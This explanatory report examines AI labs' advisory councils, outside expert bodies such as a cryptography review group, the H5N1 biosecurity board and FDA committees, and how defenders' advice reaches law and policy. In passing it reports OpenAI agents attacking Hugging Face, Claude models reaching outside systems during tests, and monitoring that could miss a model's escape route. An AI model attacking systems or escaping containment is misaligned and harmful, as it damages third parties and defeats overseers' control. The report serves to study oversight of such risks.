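In 2022, the board voted eight to four against a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to put such drones in schools, even though board members had urged the company not to announce it. Within days, nine of the twelve members had decided to resign and Smith had paused the project.

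The vote alone did not stop Axon, but the resignations drew public attention to the board's objection. Many people had also criticised the idea of armed drones in schools, so the resignations may not have been decisive. A board can use resignations as pressure only once, because most of the people who could object to the next plan will have left.

### What gives advice force

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it needs. The paper discusses options for each question but doesn't recommend a single design. A board with binding powers could prevent more harm, but a company is less likely to create one or to bring it difficult questions. Most labs have chosen advice they can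 reject, so the details of the arrangement matter a great deal.

Advice is easiest to follow before engineers have built a feature or the chief executive has announced it. By January, dropping adult mode meant breaking a public promise. A company could avoid this by listing the kinds of decision on which it will consult the council, and consulting it before any announcement. The council would also need enough time. If a council of defenders receives a model two days before launch, its members can find obvious faults but can't test the model in their daily work.

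Without access to an unreleased model, council members can judge the company's plan from a presentation, but not how often the safeguards fail. For a cyber council, the most useful access might be to two versions of the same model, one with its safeguards and one without. Members could then tell whether a poor answer came from a refusal or from a lack of ability. The company would also need to share its test results, since a few people trying prompts will miss failures that happen once in a thousand attempts.

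A lab won't show outside advisers an unreleased model unless they agree to keep its secrets, and a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help attackers. But if the agreement also covers the council members' opinions, they can't tell anyone that the company ignored their advice. A narrower agreement could protect technical details while letting members publish their recommendations after a fixed delay. The company could ask them to remove dangerous information, but not criticism.

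Members who depend on a lab's fees may hesitate to criticise it, especially if it can end their contracts at any time. Unpaid members are freer to criticise, but they can give less time, and working security engineers may not be able to take part at all. A fixed fee for a fixed term, which the lab must pay whatever the members advise, would reduce both problems. Some members will have other interests, such as an employer that buys the lab's models or wants access to a restricted one. The lab should disclose those too.

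**Appointment and removal.** A company that chooses every member can avoid likely critics without dismissing anyone. It could instead choose the first few members and let them choose the rest. Fixed terms also help if the company can end them early only for a stated reason, such as a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI's well-being council had eight members at launch, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. A later version of OpenAI's announcement lists six, without Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski. The page doesn't explain why, so readers can't tell whether they left for ordinary reasons or over a disagreement.

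A company can ignore advice without formally rejecting it. If it has to reply in writing by a deadline, someone on its staff has to read the advice and find a reason for refusing. Meta has accepted a similar duty to its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta may reject the board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly. A lab could also send its replies to a committee of its own board of directors, so that directors learn about disagreements even when the details are too sensitive to publish.

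These conditions depend on one another. A right to publish is of little use to members who have seen nothing important, and early access achieves little if nobody has to answer their objections. A duty to answer would probably be the smallest concession of the six for a lab, because the lab could keep its secrets and its final say.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Outsiders also depend on what a lab's employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

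OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what they had shared or with whom.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

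Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the investigation, and they denied being the source of a leak to the press. They also wrote that OpenAI had encouraged employees to draw on independent safety organisations, and that colleagues could no longer tell which conduct might get them fired.

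Both accounts could be partly true. A lab needs rules about sensitive information even when employees talk to an approved evaluator, and an employee can break one with good intentions. The company described its policies as clear, but the researchers thought they were following normal practice. Without the text of the policy and a description of what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell who is right.

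Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make employees more cautious with outsiders. An evaluator or council member often needs an engineer to explain a strange result or mention a test that the official report leaves out. If engineers don't know what they may say, their safest choice is to say less. The outsiders will then give worse advice and may not realise what they have missed.

OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty with written rules for each project on who may talk to outsiders, what they may share and who can approve exceptions. Five weeks after confirming the dismissals, it published terms for its embedded assessments that apply to four evaluation organisations and include a section on discussions with employees. It has published no comparable rules for its advisory councils.

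### Reputation or quiet influence?

Critics argue that advisory councils mainly lend a company their members' reputations. The company can easily announce a group of respected experts, cite it when someone questions a product, and ignore its advice. The adult mode episode fits this description well until January. OpenAI publicised the council, announced on the same day a product that its members would unanimously oppose, and told them it would proceed.

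Defenders of councils reply that the most useful advice leaves little public trace. If a member notices a badly worded warning in a draft, the company corrects it and users see only the improved version. Advisers who expect every comment to become public may also be less frank, and the company may share less with them. OpenAI's account of its parental controls supports this reply, as does its statement that the Frontier Risk Council helped it identify legitimate defensive work that its safeguards might block, but OpenAI is the only source for both.

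A lab may follow its advisory council on the wording of a message and ignore it on a profitable launch. Counting accepted recommendations would hide that difference. Suppose a lab announces that it adopted 18 of its council's 20 recommendations. If it had already planned 17 of them, the council changed only one decision. If the two it rejected were proposals to delay a dangerous model and to give testers more time, the 90% acceptance rate would be badly misleading.

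A better record would show what the company intended before it asked and what it did afterwards.

| What to record | What quiet influence would look like | What borrowed reputation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The company's draft before and after each consultation | Changes that match the advice and were not already planned | Few changes, or changes that staff had already agreed |
| The dates of the consultation and the decision | The company asks while it can still choose another option | The company asks after it has decided or made an announcement |
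| The questions put to the council | Some concern whether to launch a product | Nearly all concern wording or presentation |
| Rejected advice | The company gives reasons, and members can dispute them | The company doesn't reply |
| Members' own accounts | Members can confirm or correct the company's version | Only the company may describe the advice |

A lab could give the full record to its board or an outside auditor instead of publishing all of it immediately. The board or auditor could check a sample of drafts and publish the number of recommendations that changed a decision. The lab could release the recommendations themselves once a model was no longer sensitive. OpenAI has published something similar about its reviewers' recommendations for the gpt-oss tests.

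Even a full record would leave some doubt about what caused a change, since employees, investors and advisers often object to the same thing. For adult mode, the most informative documents would be the plan from before the January briefing and records of any changes OpenAI made before it postponed the launch in March, including the reasons staff gave for them at the time.

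## What do expert review bodies outside the labs show?

Some expert bodies outside the labs have left a fuller record of their advice than the labs' own councils have. In November 2026, a group of cryptographers assessed mathematical results that Anthropic had produced with AI. In 2011 and 2012, US biosecurity advisers considered whether journals should publish the details of experiments on a dangerous flu virus. Outside committees vote in public on medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can count how often the agency follows their votes.

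### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assesses new attacks on encryption and advises on how to disclose and respond to them. Its 21 members come from universities, research institutions and companies, and serve in a personal capacity. The group became public on 29 November 2026, amid rumours that AI labs had broken widely used encryption, as Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

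Some members had started work earlier. On 16 November, Anthropic gave several of them a collection of results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. MIT hosted a workshop on the subject at about the same time, and many attendees later appeared as members of the group, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The group published its assessment on 30 November, the same day Anthropic published the results.

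Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common methods, but nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued new standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker would have to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The standards use grids with extra algebraic structure, which makes the keys smaller but might give attackers something to exploit.

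Anthropic's attack exploits that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack is a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the number of steps grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected, so enlarging the components adds less security than they thought.

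An attack whose number of steps grows more slowly than its rivals' can still be useless at the sizes people use. For example, an older attack might take 2^(n/2) steps and a new one 2^(20(log₂ n)²). These formulas are invented, but they have the same general shapes.

| Size n | Older attack, steps | New attack, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
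| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

The new attack outperforms the older one only in the last row of the table, where neither is practical. NIST's standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, so their stronger versions stay in the same row. CIRG estimated that Anthropic's attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. The best previously known attacks need vastly less computation but are still far from practical.

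The group expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would reduce the resources needed to break the real standards. It recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a broken method quickly.

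Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, agreed that there was no imminent danger but judged the standards more harshly. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that some of the main "post-quantum" methods were not really post-quantum, and that researchers often reduce the kind of overhead that makes this attack impractical. He expected the field to fall back on lattices without the extra structure, which need larger keys. The group's advice was compatible with that, since it urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones. Aaronson and the group differ mainly in how much weight they give to future improvements.

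### Why the group asked for failed attacks

The group also asked AI labs to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they had spent on each one. Cryptographers trust a system when many capable people have tried to break it and failed. A report that a model found no weakness is therefore much stronger evidence if hundreds of copies worked on the problem for a month than if the model worked on it for an hour.

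Anthropic had already reported failing to find a better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG treated these failures, together with other results that strengthened the theory, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Without the effort figures, though, outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is.

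The same request would make sense for other tests of AI models. If a lab reports only successful jailbreaks, readers can't tell how hard its testers attacked each safeguard.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Two days after the assessment, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, a report for The Record. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

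In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption now in use (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods used and the exact dates of the discoveries.

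No public evidence shows that the Cryptography Incident Review Group had seen these findings, and its assessment covers only the lattice results. Individual members might know more without saying so. The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that, as he understood it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk.

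Anthropic may already have known about a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography when it briefed the cryptographers about lattices. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report based on unnamed sources, Anthropic found the flaw in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks between the labs and the government began in the summer, and that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

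If the October date is right, the reviewers received an accurate account of one discovery while Anthropic withheld another that worried officials more. On 30 November, one researcher who had reviewed the lattice paper told NPR that speculation had "created unnecessary alarm" and that "this is not a concern right now". That was a sound judgement of the paper, but a reader who had heard rumours about encryption in general could easily have mistaken it for an answer to those rumours.

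Anyone with the right training can read the lattice paper and repeat the group's estimate of the resources the attack requires, but for the withheld weaknesses, outsiders have only the companies' and the agencies' word that there is no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither had explained whether the findings crack the affected systems or merely weaken the assumptions behind them.

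Well-informed people filled the gap with guesses and partial accounts. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that an ordinary computer might be able to attack common elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian collected these comments and warned that panic could push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems down.

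The labs had a good reason to withhold their methods, because organisations need time to replace vulnerable encryption and a published attack would give criminals and hostile states a head start. But the labs could keep a method from the public and still let a few independent cryptographers examine the findings under a confidentiality agreement. The cryptographers would publish only whether they agree that there is no immediate threat. Soghoian argues for something similar, in which cryptographers are briefed and then free to speak.

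### How independent is the group?

Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, was the first to link publicly to the group's website. He then wrote on X that the group was independent and "not an Anthropic group", and that nobody should treat the post as an announcement. The clarification came too late to prevent confusion. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) reported that a cryptic post by Weis had fuelled rumours that Anthropic had broken encryption.

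The group's conclusion also suited Anthropic, which could present its model as capable of a major mathematical discovery that endangered nobody. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong. The group published its reasoning, Aaronson reached the same view of the immediate risk, and the group advised Anthropic to disclose failed attacks, which is more than the company had offered to do. But Anthropic decided what to show the group and when, and an independent reviewer with no control over the material can still give the public a misleading picture.

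Otto found that the group's website did not explain how it chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority, and the assessment didn't answer these questions. Anthropic gave the results to "several" members on 16 November, but the whole group published the statement, so readers can't tell how many of the 21 members checked the mathematics or whether anyone disagreed. Nothing published gives the group a right to demand a lab's findings or delay their release.

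Confidentiality was also a problem. Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a scrambled version of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, someone then used AI models to guess the title. Aaronson also asked why Anthropic had not released the paper once rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat. A larger group of reviewers can catch more mistakes but is more likely to leak, so a lab with a dangerous result has a reason to show it to fewer people.

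Campus Technology's *Academic and Industry Researchers Join Forces to Advise on AI Security* (2026) presented the group as a possible model for independent scrutiny of discoveries made with AI. The group worked quickly and explained its findings clearly, but the lab in this case wanted a review. It is unknown how the group would fare with a lab that didn't want one.

### The biosecurity board and the H5N1 papers

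In 2011, two research teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infected people, but by then it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The papers could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but they could also help someone make a pandemic strain.

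The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board could only advise the government, which could only make a request to the journals. In December 2011, the government announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members wrote in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and colleagues, 2012) that they thought the possible harm from full publication exceeded the benefits.

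The journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists and health agencies that needed them. In February 2012, a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

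The board gave several reasons for changing its advice. It concluded that the revised papers did not contain information that would immediately enable misuse. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, contrary to what many people had believed. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations would help countries watch for dangerous strains, and the board worried that secrecy would discourage countries from sharing virus samples. Officials had also found no workable way to share the full papers with only some readers, partly because of export-control and public-records laws.

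Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, had a different explanation. In a letter leaked in April, he complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce that result. Both explanations could be partly right, since the board received new information, but the officials who wanted its advice also decided what it would hear.

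This case resembles the one facing AI labs because experts had to decide how much useful but dangerous knowledge to release. The 12–6 vote shows that specialists can read the same paper, hear the same briefings and still disagree about the risk. Publishing only a verdict of "safe to release" would have hidden the fact that a third of the voters objected.

Unlike the board, a lab can use a trusted access scheme, which it can reverse. The board had to choose between full publication and a restricted version with no system for distributing the rest, and nobody can withdraw a method after a journal has printed it. Trusted access stops being an option when a lab releases a model's weights for anyone to download, or when the dangerous product is a piece of mathematics, as with the encryption findings.

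### Public votes on medicines

The FDA often seeks non-binding advice from a committee of outside doctors, scientists and patient or consumer representatives before deciding whether to approve a drug. Agency staff and the company each present their evidence, usually in an open meeting. The committee then votes on specific questions, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members vote at the same time so they can't copy each other, then state their votes and reasons for the record.

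The question, the vote and the later decision are all public, so anyone can compare them. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes, covering drugs and other medical products, and found that the FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three quarters of these disagreements, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided.

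*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found closer agreement between votes and decisions from 2010 to 2021. The agency's actions matched 88% of the votes. It approved drugs after 97% of favourable votes, but withheld approval after only 67% of unfavourable ones.

| Study | Products | Period | Decisions that departed from the advice | Typical disagreement |
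|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Schwartz and Ross | Drugs and other medical products | 2008–2015 | 22% | FDA more restrictive |
| Daval and colleagues | Prescription drugs | 2010–2021 | 12% | FDA approved after an unfavourable vote |

The studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its committees. They cover different products and kinds of decisions, and the result also depends on how researchers count a drug that the agency first rejects but approves years later. Even when votes are public, the measured rate at which an agency follows advice depends on these choices.

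Neither figure measures how much the committees influence the FDA. Committee members and agency staff look at largely the same trial data, and members read the staff's analysis before they vote. If a drug plainly works, both will favour it, and the agency would have approved it without a meeting.

Suppose agency staff wrote down their intended decision in 100 cases before each committee met. The committee agreed with them in 80 cases and disagreed in 20, and the agency switched to the committee's view in 8 of those 20. The final decision would match the committee's vote in 88 cases, but the committee would have changed only 8. The agency switched in 40% of disagreements, which is the more useful figure, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what staff intended beforehand.

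A committee can also have influence that such a count misses. The agency might approve a drug despite an unfavourable vote but add a warning that members suggested, or a company might improve its application because it expects hard questions in public.

The agency also chooses which drugs to send to a committee. Daval and colleagues found that drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. A high rate of agreement is not evidence about the decisions on which the FDA sought no advice. The same would be true for an AI lab that consulted its council only on easy questions.

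The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm shows why it matters which question an advisory committee is asked. In November 2020, a committee considered whether one favourable trial was enough to show that the drug worked, given that a second, nearly identical trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the 2023 study of committee votes. Because the vote was public, people outside the FDA could see that the agency had gone against its advisers, and on what question.

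## How does practitioners' advice reach law and public policy?

A defender's advice can become legally binding if a lab writes it into a safety framework that the law requires the lab to follow. A lab can also include the advice in its proposals for new laws, and defenders can speak to governments directly. Companies have considerable control over what officials hear, even in some letters written on defenders' behalf.

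### When a lab's framework becomes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is both the company's official framework under the California Act and a public summary of the fuller framework it keeps under the Code.

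The California Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the Act does not require them to use any. The Code, as published in July 2025, is stricter. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody suitable.

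Under these California provisions, a lab could rely on an advisory council alone, as long as it disclosed this. A council would not normally be enough under the Code, because giving an opinion on a company's plans is not the same as testing its model. Council members who were independent and ran their own tests might qualify, but they would then be working as evaluators. OpenAI's framework allows for both evaluators and expert opinions but does not commit the company to using either. The fuller framework OpenAI keeps for the EU might contain a firmer commitment.

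Suppose a council member wants OpenAI to count a well-patched company as "reasonably hardened" even if nobody watches its alerts at night. More models would then reach Tier 2 for cyberattacks. Under the framework, the change would need a sponsor inside the company, such as the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness or the chief information security officer. OpenAI's lawyers would oversee the update. If the change was material, the company would present it to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the Code. It would then publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but would not have to say who suggested it.

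OpenAI could face penalties in California for ignoring the new definition, so the council member would have gained more than most advisers do. But the risk of penalties gives OpenAI a reason to keep its governance framework vague. The company designed that framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further. OpenAI reviews the governance framework at least once a year, so advisers have a regular chance to ask for firmer wording, although they have no right to be consulted.

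### What OpenAI has asked governments to do

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed a federal law on the most severe risks, with a central role for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. On 21 October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* announced a blueprint for cyber defenders, who OpenAI thinks have a brief advantage before advanced hacking tools become widely available.

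Most of the proposals would help both defenders and OpenAI.

| Proposal | What defenders would gain | What OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Put advanced AI into defenders' hands (October) | Faster discovery and repair of flaws | More users for products it sells |
| Require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure their systems (October) | Fewer weak systems to protect | Similar duties for its competitors, though also costs of its own |
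| Address neglected problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance (October) | Help with work that a better model can't do alone | Little direct benefit |
| Require yearly independent audits of large developers (June) | An outside check on promised safeguards | Common standards, so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions |
| Require CAISI to test the most capable models before release, without a power to block them (June) | Published findings about dangerous abilities | The final decision on release |
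| Replace state laws on the same risks with a federal one (June) | Little direct benefit | One set of rules |
| Ban unevaluated frontier models from federal systems (June) | Fewer untested models on government networks | An advantage over rivals whose models lack a recognised evaluation |

The access proposal is the clearest case of mixed interests. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to provide organisations that run essential services with training, technical support and subsidised access to its cyber models and products (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). A water company with two IT staff may badly need that help, but it may also build its defences around OpenAI's tools and find them hard to replace when the subsidy ends. Public money for "access to AI" would serve defenders better if they could spend it on any suitable product, or on staff.

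The ban on unevaluated models could hurt some defenders. If commercial models refused to help a federal security team during an attack, the team could switch to a downloadable model, as Hugging Face did, only if that model had passed a recognised safety evaluation. The government could reduce this problem by evaluating the best downloadable models in advance.

The limited role OpenAI proposes for CAISI mainly protects the labs. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and developers would publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a new institution should build up its expertise before taking on more duties, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Ten days after OpenAI published this proposal, the department that houses CAISI forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable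 5. A statutory process like the one OpenAI proposed would have given defenders and Anthropic published findings to dispute, but would not have let CAISI keep the model off the market.

By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules that included evaluation "gates" before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The word "gates" suggests that a model could be blocked, which would go further than the June proposal, but it could also mean only that a test must take place.

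OpenAI's proposed whistleblower protection would cover employees who report credible concerns to company leadership, regulators or other appropriate authorities. It is unclear whether those authorities would include outside evaluators such as METR, which matters because Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR. Members of advisory councils are not employees, so the proposal would not protect them from retaliation unless Congress extended it.

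Readers can't trace these ideas to particular defenders. In the opening pages of the October blueprint, OpenAI draws on its own investigations of the attack on Hugging Face and of other misbehaviour by its models, and names no practitioners. The company described the experts behind its April action plan only by type. Members of the Frontier Risk Council may have contributed to either document, but a lawmaker who wanted to check whether OpenAI had represented their advice fairly would not know whom to ask.

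### The August letter and the House caucus

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). TechInformed later reported more than 150 signatories, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Hugging Face and major banks.

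The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks governments to:

- share threat intelligence and coordinate the response to attacks across borders
- fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money
- speed up the expansion of trusted access schemes
- give hospitals, water utilities and local governments defensive AI, authorised testing and practical help
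- impose costs on attackers

These are sensible requests, and some of the advice would be out of place in a sales pitch. For example, the letter tells organisations to use cheaper models for most work and save the most capable for the hardest problems. It also asks AI companies to pay for training and support, and to make AI agents traceable. But it does not ask governments to regulate the labs. In October, by contrast, 420 scientists called for stronger containment of cyber-capable models and mandatory reports when containment fails.

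The August letter is weak evidence of what working defenders think. Organisations signed it, whereas individual security professionals had signed the June letter against the Fable 5 order. A bank's signature shows that its management accepts the text, but its incident responders may have other priorities, such as fewer refusals during an attack. OpenAI also hosts the August letter on its website, where new signatures are "subject to approval".

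Lawmakers can also seek out experts themselves. On 19 November, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus cited the attack on Hugging Face and the Claude models that had reached outside systems during tests. It plans to bring in AI developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers and help develop legislation. It also wants to help members who don't sit on the relevant committees take part in the debate.

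A caucus is an informal group, so it can't pass a bill or compel anyone to testify. It is mainly useful to practitioners because they could explain a problem to lawmakers before a committee settles on a draft. For example, a penetration tester could point out that a ban on "exploit generation" would also cover the tests that confirm a patch works. The broad wording of the 2013 export rules on intrusion software took years to correct and would have been much easier to fix in a draft.

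In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). They want agencies to test models more rigorously, including for the ability to escape a test environment.

### The White House Accord

The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

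The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December after meeting the administration's AI task force, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether they are complying.

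Stan notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, long before anyone examines a safeguard. It also has to hire its auditor at least a month before its minimum standards are due. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor points out that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write a standard may later be reluctant to find fault with it.

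The standards are "internal". If each company writes its own, a company with lax standards could receive a better audit than one with stricter standards. Working defenders could help most before the end of January by telling the companies what the standards should require, but the published deadlines don't include any consultation with defenders.

### How an auditor differs from an adviser

OpenAI asked the members of the Frontier Risk Council to help decide where useful capability ends and misuse begins. An auditor would instead start from the company's existing decisions and check whether it keeps its promises.

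| | Adviser | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What should the company do? | Did the company meet a stated requirement? |
| Basis for judgement | Professional experience | A written standard and evidence, such as records and test results |
| Access needed | Enough to understand the choice | Enough to check the company's claims, including unfavourable records |
| Independence | Helpful, but an adviser with an interest can still be right | Essential, because others rely on the conclusion |
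| Result | Recommendations, which may conflict | A formal conclusion, with any failures to comply |

Suppose a lab promises to review wrongly blocked requests from verified defenders within five days. An auditor examines 60 complaints and finds that the lab reviewed 57 of them (95%) on time. The auditor might conclude that the lab largely kept its promise, while an incident responder would object that five days is far too long for a hospital under attack. Both would be right, but the lab would learn only from the responder that it should change the rule.

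The same person shouldn't normally advise on a safeguard and then audit it. A council member who persuaded a lab to adopt the five-day rule would have a reason to defend it. A lab could still ask former advisers to train its auditors, who may know how to examine records but not which security records matter. An auditor who lacks that knowledge might confirm that a company monitors its test network but not notice that the monitoring misses the connection a model could use to escape.

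An evaluator tests the model directly, while an auditor checking a company's controls may only need to confirm that the company ran its promised tests and acted on the results. Hiring an auditor under the White House accord would therefore not automatically satisfy the EU Code's request for independent model evaluations.

The accord also raises the question of who checks the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) called this a loophole. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so strict rules on who may audit could bring it business. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. In its June proposal, OpenAI suggested that CAISI certify the organisations that carry out technical assessments and offer grants to help new ones develop. The government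 could extend certification to the accord's auditors and withdraw it from firms that repeatedly miss serious problems.

### Who chooses the experts lawmakers hear?

Companies can mislead lawmakers by choosing which practitioners they hear from. Suppose 70 of 100 experienced defenders support a proposed rule and 30 oppose it. A company that dislikes the rule could introduce lawmakers only to ten of the 30. Each would give an honest opinion based on experience, but the lawmakers might conclude that the profession was united against the rule.

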